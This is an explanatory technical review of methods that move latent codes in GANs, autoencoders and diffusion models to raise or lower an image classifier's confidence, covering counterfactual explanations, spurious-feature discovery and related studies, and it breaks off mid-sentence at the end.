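# Interpreting latent directions in generative models that raise or lower classifier confidence

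## What is a latent direction, and how can it change a classifier's confidence?

A generator G is a trained model that turns a list of numbers z, called the latent embedding or latent code, into an output G(z), here usually an image. In a good generator, a small change to z makes a small change to the image, such as turning a face slightly or making the hair a shade lighter. A latent direction is a vector added to z to change the output in a systematic way.

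An image classifier works the other way round, from image to numbers. For each of its classes, such as "cat" or "blond", it computes a raw score, the logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. Join the two models and every latent embedding has a score:

z → G(z) → logit → probability

Researchers move the latent code z along a latent direction and measure how the classifier's output changes. If the probability of "blond" rises from 0.1 to 0.9, comparing the images generated before and after the change may show which visible features the classifier responds to.

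With two classes, a logit s becomes a probability p by the formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), so a logit of 0 means a probability of 0.5. With more classes, the probability of a class is e raised to its logit, divided by the sum of e raised to each class's logit (the softmax). This probability is the classifier's confidence, which may not match how often the classifier is right. For example, a classifier can give 0.99 confidence to its predictions for 1,000 images and be wrong about 200 of them.

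*Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2016) applied such a chain to classifiers of everyday objects and scenes. It kept the weights of both networks fixed and changed only the generator's input code to find an image with a high logit for one class, such as "candle". The chain does not require images, and *Play Like Champions* (2026) applies it to game data by moving a latent embedding to raise the logit of winning against a particular opponent.

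### Where the latent embedding comes from

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks that train against each other. The generator makes images from random vectors, and the discriminator estimates whether an image came from the training data. The generator learns to make images that the discriminator misclassifies as training data. The space of random vectors is the basic latent space. StyleGAN2, a GAN common in this research, also has other latent spaces. Its mapping network first converts the random vector into a point in an intermediate latent space, which Alipour, Lahiri and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Image Classifiers Using Contrastive Counterfactuals in Generative Latent Spaces*, describe as better regulated for finding interpretable attributes. StyleSpace is deeper in the generator, and changing a single coordinate there often changes one visible attribute.

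An autoencoder has an encoder, which compresses an image into a short vector, and a decoder, which rebuilds the image from that vector. Training minimises the difference between the original and rebuilt images. The decoder then serves as the generator and the short vector as z. *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2025) used a variational autoencoder, a type with a smoother latent space, to represent 784-pixel images of handwritten digits with 64 latent numbers.

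Diffusion models generate an image by starting from noise and removing it over many steps. According to *CounterFlow* (Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues, 2026), they now dominate image generation. In the plain version, the noisy picture at every step is a latent with as many numbers as the finished image. Latent diffusion models run the same process in the compressed space of an autoencoder. Both produce a trajectory of latents, and a search can act at any point along it. *SCE-LITE-HQ* (2026) writes each latent as a_t·z₀ + b_t·ε, a weighted mix of the clean latent z₀ and random noise ε.

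The choice of generator matters when the starting point is a real photograph. An autoencoder supplies z directly, but an ordinary GAN has no encoder, so the researcher has to search for a z whose image resembles the photograph. This search is called GAN inversion, and the match is imperfect. When Dombrowski, Gerken and colleagues (2022) inverted celebrity photographs this way in *Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals with Generative Models*, one person's arm was reconstructed incorrectly and busy backgrounds changed. These errors are present before the researcher moves z in any direction.

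### Why not change the pixels?

Following the gradient of a classifier's logit with respect to the pixels raises the score quickly without a generator, but the change to the image can be hard to see. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) reported that a hardly perceptible change to an image, chosen to increase the network's error, can make the network misclassify it. Such an image is called an adversarial example.

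Even untrained networks can have this weakness. Daniely and Mehalel (2026) proved in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* that it arises with high probability in convolutional networks (the standard design for images) with random weights, a fixed number of layers and smooth activation functions. The logit of such a network is at most some constant a in size, its gradient has at least some constant length C, and the gradient hardly changes over short distances. Moving the image a distance of 2a/C along the gradient, or against it if the logit is positive, therefore changes the logit by more than a and flips its sign. This distance doesn't depend on the number of pixels, while the image's length as a vector grows with the square root of that number. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels has roughly 200,000 values, so the change needed is, up to a constant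 factor, about 1/450 of the image's length.

Dombrowski and colleagues compared the two kinds of search. They started from a face that their classifier labelled "not blond" and raised the probability of "blond" to about 0.99 twice, once by changing pixels and once by changing z. The pixel search added what looks like unstructured noise, whereas the latent search changed the hair. They also built a toy case in which the data lie on a helix in three-dimensional space, to measure exactly how far each search moved away from the data. Across 1,000 successful searches, the median distance from the helix was 2.34 for steps in the input space and 0.01 for steps in latent space.

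Balasubramanian, Sharpe and colleagues (2020), in *Latent-CF*, counted the pixels altered when turning handwritten fours into nines and nines into fours. Plain gradient descent on pixels altered 96.9% of them, and the same search in an autoencoder's latent space altered 29.7%. A pixel search with extra penalties altered only 15.5%, but it took about five times as long as the latent search, and its penalties also used an autoencoder to keep the images realistic.

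The goal of these searches is a counterfactual image: a version of an image, changed as little as possible, that the classifier scores differently. Let x₀ be the original, y₁ the target class and d a measure of distance. Sevellec and colleagues show that minimising d(x′, x₀) among images x′ that the classifier assigns to y₁ can produce an adversarial example. They therefore also require x′ to be plausible as a member of the target class, with a probability density of at least some ε under the distribution of real images of that class. Nobody can compute that density for photographs, so the generator is used as a substitute.

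A classifier's confidence is an imperfect measure of whether an image resembles the target class. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) compares several latent searches on animal photographs with StyleGAN2. Plain gradient steps in the latent space z flipped the classifier's answer in 92% of cases, and a version with a penalty on pixel distance flipped it in 98%. Their "semantic margins" were −0.14 and −0.48 respectively. This margin is positive when the new image lies among real images of the target class in the feature space of a network hardened against adversarial examples. The paper's own method flipped 95% of answers, slightly fewer than the penalised search, but had a margin of 0.74. The margin probably favours that method, which optimises in a similar feature space, but the flip rates alone would not have shown the difference.

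### The gradient and the dot product

The gradient of the logit with respect to z is a vector with one entry per latent dimension. Each entry gives the rate at which the logit rises as that dimension increases. For a small step u, the new logit is approximately

s(z + u) ≈ s(z) + ∇s · u

where the last term is the dot product: multiply each entry of the gradient by the matching entry of u and add up the results. A step along the gradient raises the logit fastest for its length. A step at right angles to it leaves the logit about where it was.

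Software computes this gradient by working backwards from the logit to the pixels, then from the pixels to z. Let J be the generator's Jacobian, the matrix of how fast each pixel value changes with each latent dimension. If g is the gradient with respect to the pixels, the gradient with respect to z is Jᵀg. A small step of size η along Jᵀg changes the image by about η·JJᵀg, whereas the same step in pixel space changes it by η·g. The extra factor JJᵀ filters out changes that the generator cannot make and shrinks those it makes only weakly. Dombrowski and colleagues proved that for a well-trained normalizing flow (an invertible generator with as many latent numbers as pixels), JJᵀ shrinks changes that lead away from the real data to zero as the data narrow to a thin surface. For autoencoders and GANs, they needed stronger assumptions, including that the generator can produce all of the data.

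A made-up example with three latent dimensions shows the arithmetic. Let

logit = 2z₁ + 0.5z₂ − 1

with z₃ unused. The gradient is (2, 0.5, 0) everywhere. Starting from z = (0, 0, 0):

| Step | Logit after the step | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| none | −1 | 0.27 |
| 1 unit along z₁ | 1 | 0.73 |
| 1 unit along z₂ | −0.5 | 0.38 |
| 1 unit along z₃ | −1 | 0.27 |
| 1 unit along z₁ and −4 along z₂ | −1 | 0.27 |

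In the last row, the step is long and moves along two dimensions that each affect the score, but the score doesn't change because their effects cancel. A large step in latent space is therefore not evidence of a large effect, even when it involves influential dimensions.

Because this logit is linear in z, the dot product gives the exact change in the logit for steps of any length. Some methods deliberately create this linearity. *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (2026) replaces the classifier with a linear approximation in latent space, so it can calculate directly how far to move along a chosen direction to reverse the score. In the example, raising the logit from −1 to 1 takes one unit along z₁ or four along z₂, and can't be done by moving along z₃. With a real generator and classifier, the gradient varies across latent space, so a search recomputes it after every step.

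### Saturation

In the table, a rise of two in the logit took the probability from 0.27 to 0.73, but the same rise from 4 to 6 takes it only from 0.982 to 0.998. This is because the probability curve flattens at both ends, which is called saturation. Its slope is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a logit of 0, about 0.018 at 4 and about 0.002 at 6. If directions are ranked by the change in probability, a direction can seem to do almost nothing to an image the classifier was already sure of, even though it moved the logit as far as in a doubtful image. A search that follows the gradient of the probability also becomes very slow where the curve is flat. Many methods compare logits for this reason.

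In a classifier with several classes, a class can gain probability without any change in its own logit. Suppose the target class and one rival each have a logit of 2, and so a probability of 0.5. If the rival's logit drops to 0, the target's probability rises to 0.88. A direction that does this has made the image look less like the rival, not more like the target. The change in probability shows up in the difference between the two logits but not in the target's logit alone.

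### Score, image and reliance

It is easy to confuse whether a latent direction moves the classifier's score, what it changes in the image, and whether the classifier relies on that change. The made-up example shows only whether each direction moves the score. Its z₃ might change the whole background, and its z₁ might both lighten the hair and add lipstick while the classifier responds only to the lipstick.

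Goetschalckx, Andonian and colleagues (2019), in *GANalyze*, used MemNet, a network that predicts how memorable an image is. MemNet is not a classifier, but the same steps apply to one. They trained a single direction θ so that moving from z to z + αθ would raise MemNet's score by α. On 1,500 test sets of five images each, the score rose by 0.68 per unit of α, short of the intended 1 but very consistent. They then inspected the images, listed what seemed to change, and measured it. The main object grew larger, rounder and more central, and the colours grew brighter. In a memory game, people recognised repeated images more often as α increased, as MemNet had predicted. It remains unclear which of the changes MemNet responds to, because size, position and brightness all changed together.

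Alipour and colleagues had the same problem with faces. Their method learns shifts in latent space for named attributes, such as baldness or heavy makeup, and estimates how often each shift flips a classifier's "attractive" label. Other attributes changed along with the intended one, and they acknowledge that the method does not separate the effects. A high score for makeup may therefore partly reflect other attributes that changed with it.

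Nguyen and colleagues used the example of a lawn mower to argue for using synthetic images. A photograph of a mower on grass doesn't show whether the classifier responds to the grass. If an image synthesised to raise the "lawn mower" logit contains grass, they reasoned, one can be more confident that the classifier responds to it. The grass is some evidence of this, but a generator trained on photographs of mowers on lawns may produce grass with any mower, whether or not the grass adds to the logit. Testing this requires removing the grass without changing the mower and scoring the image again.

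The features a classifier relies on can also differ from those that matter in the world. In *Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis*, He and Gori (2026) object that counterfactual images inherit the classifier's shortcuts and calibration errors. For medical scans, they leave out the classifier and swap the features that distinguish patients from healthy people. Inherited shortcuts are a defect for a doctor who wants to know what a disease looks like, but they are what someone auditing the classifier needs to find.

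## How are directions that raise or lower confidence found?

Most current methods derive from three procedures for GANs and autoencoders. The first trains a single latent direction to raise the score of any image. The second fits a boundary between high-scoring and low-scoring embeddings and moves across it. The third runs a new search from each image and returns the displacement from the starting embedding to the final one.

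### One direction for every image

Goetschalckx and colleagues trained their memorability direction θ with BigGAN, a generator that takes a class label y, such as "cheeseburger", alongside the latent embedding z. The label stays fixed, so θ changes how the cheeseburger looks and not what the object is. The weights of the generator and the scoring network also stay fixed. Each training step goes as follows:

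1. Draw a random z, a random class y and a random number α between −0.5 and 0.5.
2. Generate G(z, y) and compute its score A.
3. Generate G(z + αθ, y) and score that image too.
4. Adjust θ to bring the second score closer to the first score plus α.

The loss is the average squared miss:

L(θ) = E[(A(G(z + αθ, y)) − (A(G(z, y)) + α))²]

Training used 400,000 random embeddings. Because α can be negative, the same direction θ can raise or lower the score. With a classifier, the logit is a better choice for the scoring function A than the probability, since a probability of 0.9 can't increase by 0.5.

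The method reached slopes of 0.68 for memorability, 0.72 with a network that rates aesthetics, and 0.44 with one that rates how positive an image feels, all short of the intended 1. The squared loss produces a shortfall whenever images respond differently to the same step. Suppose there is one latent number, and raising it by 1 raises the score by 2 in half of the images and by 1 in the other half. The loss is smallest at θ = 0.6, where the scores rise by 1.2α and 0.6α, or 0.9α on average. If the same step lowered the score by 1 in the second half, the best θ would be 0.2. The average slope would be only 0.1, and half of the images would move the wrong way. A low slope can therefore mean that no single direction suits all images, but it can also mean that the score flattens out.

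The three directions changed different things even though the generator was the same, so the differences must come from the scoring networks. The aesthetics direction altered lighting and depth of field, while lowering the emotion score often turned the subject's gaze away from the camera.

### A boundary fitted in latent space

Training θ requires the gradient of the score, but the scores alone are also enough to find a direction. Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*, generated 500,000 faces and used a separate network to score each one for attributes such as age and smiling. For each attribute, they kept the 10,000 embeddings with the highest scores and the 10,000 with the lowest. They trained a linear support vector machine (SVM) on 70% of these to find a flat boundary between the two groups. The latent direction is the unit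 vector n perpendicular to this boundary. Moving from z to z + αn takes the embedding towards the high-scoring side.

This assumes that the score rises in proportion to the distance from the boundary. The boundaries were right at least 95.6% of the time on the remaining 30% of the extreme embeddings, but on 480,000 random embeddings their accuracy ranged from 75.3% for age to 90.3% for pose. A flat boundary separates the clear cases well but describes ordinary faces less accurately.

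Schutte, Moindrot and colleagues (2021), in *Using StyleGAN for Visual Interpretability of Deep Learning Models on Medical Images*, used the same idea to explain a classifier. Their method, developed at the medical AI company Owkin, has four steps:

1. Train StyleGAN2 on the medical images.
2. Generate images from random points w in its intermediate latent space, and train an encoder to recover w from each image.
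3. Label the generated images with the classifier, and fit a logistic regression σ(a·w + b) that predicts these labels from w. Here σ is the function that turns a logit into a probability.
4. Encode a real image, add a multiple of the weight vector a, and generate the result.

The logistic regression reached an AUC of 80% for a classifier of knee osteoarthritis and 95% for a classifier that detects tumours in microscope images of lymph nodes. AUC measures the fit as the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. But the knee images reconstructed better. Three radiologists could tell synthetic knee X-rays from real ones only 58% of the time, while the lymph node images did not reconstruct perfectly. The lymph node edits therefore followed a more accurate direction but started from a less faithful copy of the image.

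In both cases, a is the direction in which the logistic regression's score rises fastest, but the classifier's own score may rise faster in another direction. Scoring the edited images with the original classifier shows how closely the two scores agree.

A fitted boundary is closely related to an average gradient. If z follows a standard normal distribution, then by Stein's lemma the coefficients of a least-squares linear fit to the score equal the average gradient of the score over all z. SVMs and logistic regression minimise other losses, so for them the relation is only approximate. Still, it suggests that a fitted boundary will largely miss a latent dimension that raises the score of some images and lowers that of others, because the effects cancel.

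Le Coz, Herbin and Adjed (2022), in *Leveraging generative models to characterize the failure conditions of image classifiers*, looked for directions along which a classifier's performance falls. Their classifier recognized handwritten digits, half of them blurred and noisy. They computed the gradient of the correct class's score with respect to each StyleSpace coordinate, averaged it over many images, and ranked the coordinates by the result. They then moved one coordinate at a time until the probability of the correct class fell to 0.50. Of the top ten coordinates, three seemed to add noise, three to deform the digit, three to hide parts of it and one to make it fainter.

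The three researchers also compared the values of these coordinates in correctly and wrongly classified images. The distributions differed clearly for the top three coordinates but not for three random ones. A coordinate can matter on average but have no effect at a given starting point. Some highly ranked coordinates had no effect when the researchers started from the average image of a class, so they skipped these.

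### A separate search for each image

Latent-CF, the method of Balasubramanian and colleagues, avoids averaging by searching from one image at a time:

1. Encode the image to get its embedding z.
2. Decode z, and measure how far the classifier's probability for the target class is from a chosen value p.
3. If the gap is larger than a set tolerance, move z a small step along the gradient that shrinks it, and repeat step 2.
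4. Otherwise stop. The decoded image is the counterfactual.

The search ends at the decision boundary when p is 0.5 and goes further into the target class when p is higher. The result stays close to the original only because the search starts there and stops early, since nothing in the loss keeps it close.

Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Realistic Individual Recourse and Actionable Explanations in Black-Box Decision Making Systems*, had included a distance penalty in a similar method called REVISE. Its loss is

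ℓ(f(G(z)), y′) + λ·c(x₀, G(z))

where ℓ measures how far the classifier f is from giving the target answer y′, and c is the distance between the original x₀ and the new output. A larger λ puts more weight on staying close. The penalty goes back to *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), which searched over the inputs themselves and minimised λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x₀, x′). In that formula λ multiplies the classifier's term, so a larger λ has the opposite effect.

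The penalty keeps the displacement small but lowers the confidence reached. In the earlier made-up example, the logit is 2z₁ + 0.5z₂ − 1, and suppose the search starts from z = (0, 0, 0) and aims for a logit of 1. Minimising (logit − 1)² + λ|u|² over the displacement u gives u = 2g/(|g|² + λ), where g = (2, 0.5, 0) is the gradient and the factor 2 in the numerator is the gap between the starting and target logits.

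| λ | Length of u | Final logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| 4.25 | 0.49 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.29 | −0.40 | 0.40 |

Above λ = 4.25, the search ends before the classifier's answer changes. Joshi and colleagues choose λ by cross-validation.

In this example, the penalty shortens the displacement without changing its direction, because it measures distance in latent space. REVISE measures distance in the output, so its penalty also changes the direction. For small steps, u becomes proportional to (JᵀJ)⁻¹g, where J is the generator's Jacobian. Suppose a unit of z₁ changes the image ten times as much as a unit of z₂, and the two changes don't overlap. Per unit of change in the image, z₁ raises the logit by 0.2 and z₂ by 0.5. The penalised search therefore moves 25 times as far along z₂ as along z₁, although a unit of z₁ raises the logit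 four times as much as a unit of z₂.

With images, such a penalty can make the search produce adversarial examples again. In the comparison by Zaher and colleagues, the penalised search, REVISE, produced images closer to the originals in pixels than the search without a penalty did (a distance of 0.73 against 1.49). But in the features of a hardened network, REVISE's images were farther from the originals than those from the paper's own method (2.70 against 0.31). Joshi and colleagues had tested REVISE on credit records, where each number has a meaning and a small change is easier to interpret than a small change in pixels.

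A variant that needs less computation calculates only one gradient per image. In *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift* (2021), Cohen, Brooks and colleagues explained chest X-ray classifiers by following that gradient in a straight line through the latent space of an autoencoder. For each image, they searched for a range of step sizes over which the prediction falls by 30% and rises by 5%. Smaller steps barely changed the prediction, and larger ones distorted the image. They settled on a latent embedding of 4,608 numbers, because a large one gave spotty changes that didn't clearly alter the disease and a very small one lost details such as the ribs.

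### One average direction or many displacements

| Method | What it returns | What it needs from the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Shared direction (Goetschalckx and colleagues) | one vector for all images | gradients during training |
| Fitted boundary (Shen and colleagues, Schutte and colleagues) | one vector for all images | scores or labels for many generated images |
| Single gradient (Cohen and colleagues) | one straight line per image | one gradient per image, then scores |
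| Repeated gradient steps (Balasubramanian and colleagues) | one displacement per image | a gradient at every step |

A second experiment by Balasubramanian and colleagues, on 1,000 loan customers who a classifier predicted would default, shows how much an average hides. Latent-CF raised the credit score by 13% on average, and the average size of the change was also 13%, so the score rose in practically every case. The loan amount rose by only 4% on average, but the average size of the change was 26%, because the amount rose for some customers and fell for others. An average direction would keep the rise in the credit score but lose most of the change in the loan amount.

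Averaging has an advantage too, because quirks of individual images tend to cancel out. A displacement from a single search may include changes that have little to do with the score. It also doesn't show the path the search took, which can bend, so an embedding halfway along the displacement may lie off that path and have an unexpected score.

Editing along a straight line works only over a limited distance. Shen and colleagues found that it worked well near the boundary, but that beyond about 5 units from it the faces no longer looked like the same person. Their embeddings had 512 numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution. An embedding's component along any fixed direction therefore exceeds 5 in size less than once in a million draws, so the generator has had almost no training there. Straight lines worked better over long distances in StyleGAN's intermediate latent space. *High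 Resolution Face Editing with Masked GAN Latent Code Optimization* (2021) repeated the method in the latent space of StyleGAN2 and found the same trade-off. Small steps barely changed the attribute, and large ones tended to change the person's identity. A step of 1 was the best compromise there, but distances in different latent spaces aren't comparable.

A straight line between the embeddings of two good images can also pass through points that produce bad ones. When Zaher and colleagues followed such lines, some of the images along the way had warped shapes, deformed textures or no clear class.

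### What later work changed

The memorability direction worked only on images that BigGAN had generated, because there was no encoder for photographs. Schutte and colleagues added an encoder after training the generator. StylEx, which *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023) applied to medical images, trains the encoder and generator together.

Zaher and colleagues replaced the straight line with a curve. Their method starts with a series of points on a line between the original image and any example of the target class. It adjusts the points between the two ends so that the images change as smoothly as possible, as measured by the features of a hardened network. It then moves the target end back towards the original while keeping the classifier's answer in the target class. The method needs an example of the target class and a third network, and the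 result depends on that network's measure of similarity.

Other researchers kept the straight line but changed the latent space. *Clarity* (2022) trained a new classifier directly on the latent embeddings of a variational autoencoder and measured distance in that latent space. Computing the gradient was up to ten times faster than in REVISE because the gradient no longer passed through the decoder. However, the explanation applies to the new classifier, so it doesn't help someone auditing an existing one.

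Zhao, Broelemann and Kasneci (2023), in *Counterfactual Explanation via Search in Gaussian Mixture Distributed Latent Space*, kept the original classifier and used its predictions to train an autoencoder. The embeddings of images that the classifier puts in the same class form one bell-shaped (Gaussian) cluster. A second encoder stores features unrelated to the class, such as the slant of a digit, which the search for a counterfactual does not change. The search uses no gradients and moves in a straight line from the image's embedding toward the centre of the target cluster, stopping where the classifier's probability reaches 0.5.

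Jiang, Leofante and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesising Counterfactual Explanations via Label-Conditional Gaussian Mixture Variational Autoencoders*, gave each class several clusters, so that a class can have several typical forms. Their variational autoencoder learns from the labels that the classifier predicts, not the true ones. To explain an input, their search algorithm LAPACE:

1. encodes it as z_x;
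2. draws a straight line to the centre z_c of each cluster of the target class, (1 − τ)z_x + τz_c, with τ running from 0 to 1;
3. decodes points along each line and scores them with the classifier.

With three clusters per class, the three lines from a handwritten 5 to a target of 7 ended in three styles of 7, one with a dash through the stem. The changed digits appeared at a τ of roughly 0.7 and above.

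The numerical tests used four tabular datasets, such as credit records, with two classifiers each. The classifier gave every cluster centre the intended label, so each line was certain to reach the target class. A user can stop at the first point where the label changes, which is closest to the original, or continue to the centre, which is more typical of the class. The centres also kept their label in every retrained classifier. Small changes to the input did not change the end points, because the method is designed to lead every input to the same few centres. The autoencoder did less well on data with many categorical features. A new classifier trained on its synthetic data was at most 2.8 percentage points less accurate than one trained on real data when all features were continuous, but about 13 points less accurate on the census dataset *adult*, where seven of the 13 features were categorical.

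Fixed end points also change what a direction means. A gradient search follows the classifier's score, whereas a line to a cluster centre leads to the autoencoder's typical member of the class, and the classifier only determines where along the line the classification changes. The dash through the 7 came from one of the learned clusters, so its presence is not evidence that a classifier needs a dash to recognise a 7. Jiang and colleagues could suppress the dash by adding a penalty on pixels in that area.

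Confidence can also be controlled without searching for a direction. Le Coz, Herbin and Adjed (2024), in *Explaining an image classifier with a generative model conditioned by uncertainty*, trained a StyleGAN2 generator that takes the classifier's confidence as an extra input. Lowering this input while keeping the others fixed should produce a version of the same digit that the classifier is less confident about. The digits did look harder to recognize, mostly because of their shape, noise and blur. But the requested confidence was only loosely correlated with the classifier's actual confidence, and the two could be quite different for a single image. During training, the discriminator assessed whether each generated image suited the requested confidence, and the classifier never scored the generated images.

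## How does the search work with diffusion and flow models?

With a GAN or an autoencoder, the search changes a single vector z. A diffusion model has no single equivalent of z, because it usually takes a text prompt embedding as well as starting noise, and it makes an image over 20 to 50 denoising steps. With a deterministic sampler such as DDIM, which adds no new noise during these steps, the starting noise and the text embedding together determine the image. A search can change either of them, or any of the partly denoised states in between.

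### One guided generation

*SCE-LITE-HQ* defines each state as a mix of the clean latent z₀ and noise ε: z_t = a_t·z₀ + b_t·ε. In a diffusion model, a_t² + b_t² = 1. A rectified flow model, a newer type that learns straight paths between noise and images, uses a_t = 1 − t and b_t = t. In that case, t = 0 gives the clean latent and t = 1 gives pure noise.

From z_t, a diffusion network predicts the noise ε, and a flow network predicts the velocity v = ε − z₀. Either prediction gives an estimate of the clean latent in one step:

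diffusion: ẑ₀ = (z_t − b_t·ε̂)/a_t

flow: ẑ₀ = z_t − t·v̂

For example, if a latent has one value, z₀ = 2, with ε = −1 and t = 0.5, then the noisy state is 0.5 and the velocity is −3. The estimate is 0.5 − 0.5 × (−3) = 2, the original value. A real network can't recover z₀ exactly, because many clean images could lead to the same noisy state. It is trained to minimise squared error, so it predicts roughly the average of those images, which is blurry when there is a lot of noise.

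Suppose a photograph shows a person with dark hair and the target class is "blond". *SCE-LITE-HQ* proceeds as follows:

1. Encode the photograph as z₀ and mix it with noise to get z_t.
2. Take one denoising step.
3. Estimate the clean latent ẑ₀ from the current state and decode it into an image.
4. Score this image, and compute the gradient of the loss for "blond" with respect to ẑ₀.
5. Move z_t against this gradient, and also back towards z₀ to keep the change small.
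6. Compare the decoded estimate with the photograph. Where they hardly differ, put the original latent values back.
7. Repeat from step 2 until no noise remains, and decode the result.

Step 5 applies a gradient computed for the clean estimate directly to the noisy state, which avoids computing a gradient through the denoising network.

The search is a variant of classifier guidance, which *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) explains through Bayes' theorem. The gradient of log p(z_t | y) is the gradient of log p(z_t) plus the gradient of log p(y | z_t). The diffusion model supplies the first term and the classifier the second. In practice, the search replaces the predicted noise ε̂ with ε̂ − b_t·∇log p(y | z_t).

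An ordinary classifier can't reliably supply its term because it was trained on clean images and z_t is noisy. Like *Clarity*, training a new classifier on noisy images leaves the original one unexplained. Scoring the one-step estimate keeps the original classifier, but the gradients come from blurry images in the early steps.

### Gradients through the whole generation

*End-to-End Diffusion Latent Optimization Improves Classifier Guidance* (Wallace, Gokul and colleagues, 2023) introduced DOODL, which generates the finished image and scores that instead of the one-step estimate. It then follows the gradient back through all 50 generation steps to the starting noise. Storing every intermediate result would take nearly a terabyte of memory, so DOODL uses a sampler whose steps can be reversed exactly and recomputes those results as needed.

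After each update, DOODL rescales the noise to its original length. Random noise with d values has a length close to √d, which is about 128 for the 16,384 values in the latent of Stable Diffusion 1.4, the text-to-image model DOODL uses. The model was trained on hardly any noise of other lengths, so it tends to produce worse images from such noise.

Wallace and colleagues tested DOODL on bird species, dog breeds and aircraft that Stable Diffusion often generates incorrectly when given only their names. They measured the results by FID, the distance between generated and real images in the features of a separate network, where lower is better. DOODL lowered FID by 3.2% for birds, 5.3% for dogs and 0.4% for aircraft, while guidance by one-step estimates raised it by 6.1%, 0.3% and 13.7%, respectively. But each DOODL update took about 45 seconds, and a search typically needs 10 to 50 updates,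 whereas the one-step method took 33 seconds in total.

### Searching for a classifier's mistakes

DOODL used classifiers to make better images. Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023), in *DiG-IN*, used a similar search to examine the classifiers themselves. They optimised the text side as well as the starting noise. At each step, Stable Diffusion predicts the noise once with the prompt's embedding C and once with the embedding ∅ of an empty prompt, and then exaggerates the difference:

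ε̂ = ε(C) + w·(ε(C) − ε(∅))

Augustin and colleagues gave each step its own copy of the embeddings C and ∅ and optimised all the copies. Each embedding has 77 × 768 numbers, so a 20-step generation has about 2.4 million embedding values to adjust, compared with 16,384 in the noise. To discourage adversarial examples, they averaged the loss over 16 random crops of the image with a little noise added.

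The search was first used to find images on which two classifiers disagree. Starting from the prompt "a photograph of a" followed by the class name, it maximises p_f(y) − p_g(y), the difference between the probabilities that classifiers f and g give to class y. The step size for the text embeddings was 100 times the step size for the noise. With the optimiser used, 15 steps move each noise value by only about 0.004, while the values are typically around 1 in size. The search can therefore change the text embeddings far more than the noise.

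One comparison involved CLIP, a model that matches images with text, used here as a classifier that compares an image with the name of each class. The other classifier had learned the classes from labelled ImageNet photographs. The search found images that CLIP misclassified in ways related to the wording of the class names:

| What the image showed | CLIP's class |
|---|---|
| a waffle | waffle iron |
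| a stone arch bridge | steel arch bridge |
| a spoon on a wooden table | wooden spoon |
| a bar in outer space | space bar |

Augustin and colleagues then looked for real photographs with the same content. They found many that confirmed the bridge and spoon errors, but only a few for "space bar". Some kinds of waffle also fooled the other classifier. When they replaced that classifier with another, the search found the same CLIP errors. In ImageNet's validation set, CLIP labelled 14% of the "viaduct" images (seven of the 50 real photographs) as steel arch bridges.

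A second comparison paired a standard classifier with one hardened against adversarial examples. Images that only the hardened classifier recognised kept the shape of the object but had smooth, cartoon-like surfaces. Optimising for images that only the standard classifier recognised gave richer textures and altered shapes. This agrees with earlier evidence that hardened classifiers rely more on shape.

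### Neurons and spurious features

The same search can maximise the activation of one neuron in the classifier's last hidden layer. Augustin and colleagues chose the starting prompt automatically from objects in the five training images that activated the neuron most. Four neurons that all seemed to respond to water responded most strongly to different kinds of water, and the image made for one did not strongly activate the others. The generated images activated their neurons more than any training image did. The method shows one thing that activates a neuron, but other things may activate it too.

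The experiments on spurious features used ResNet-50 classifier neurons that Singla and Feizi had earlier labelled "core" (responding to the object) or "spurious" (responding to something else). Each search started from a real test photograph and looked for settings that reproduce it. It then raised or lowered the neuron's activation, with a penalty on changes to the object but not to the background.

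For a neuron linked to "fiddler crab", raising the activation added sand to the background and lowering it removed the sand. For "prairie chicken", the same happened with dry grass. The animals hardly changed, but the classifier's confidence in the class changed greatly. An earlier method that changes pixels directly produced higher activations, but its images showed mostly artificial patterns, and confidence in the class usually fell.

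Augustin and colleagues also used a heatmap to measure how much of each neuron's activation came from outside the object. The share was 0.86 for the spurious fiddler crab neuron and 0.50 for a core neuron of the same class. It ranged from 0.77 to 0.86 across four spurious neurons and from 0.31 to 0.50 across four core neurons. They acknowledge that the search inflates these shares, because the background is the only part of the image it can change freely. The difference between the groups is still informative because the search treated both the same way, but the sample is only eight neurons, chosen for their existing labels.

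The crab stays in the picture throughout, so this experiment shows that sand adds to the score, but not that sand alone is enough. A further test comes closer to showing that the background can be enough without the object. Starting from images of a fireboat and an alligator, the search maximised a combination of neurons that contributes to the score for "great white shark". The water surface changed and the classifier's prediction became "great white shark", although no shark appeared and the boat and the alligator were still visible.

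### Counterfactual photographs

To make a counterfactual, Augustin and colleagues start from a caption of the photograph and replace the name of the original class with that of the target class. The generator then produces an edited image with roughly the same layout. The search then raises the target class's log-probability while penalizing changes outside the object, which a segmentation model outlines.

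Thirty volunteers compared the results with those of DVCE, an earlier diffusion method that also needs a hardened classifier. They preferred the new images in 59.5% of cases and DVCE's in 18.1%, and rated the two equal in the rest. They judged 76.0% of the new images realistic, against 40.4% for DVCE. The study left out cases in which either method failed to reach a confidence of 0.8.

Changing the caption first makes the result harder to interpret, because Stable Diffusion adds some features of the target class in response to the class name, before the classifier has any influence. The search still contributes. In one example, the edited caption alone turned a hound into a dog that the classifier scored at 0.00 probability of being a redbone, and the search raised this to 0.99. Comparing the images before and after the search would isolate what the classifier's gradient contributed. The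 method also depends on the generator being able to depict the class. For "Clumber", a breed of spaniel, Stable Diffusion produced a human, and the search couldn't correct it.

### A flow that replaces the gradient

Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LeapFactual*, removed the classifier's gradient from the search. They train a flow on the latent embeddings of an existing autoencoder or GAN, and give it the label that the classifier predicts for each image. A counterfactual then takes two movements:

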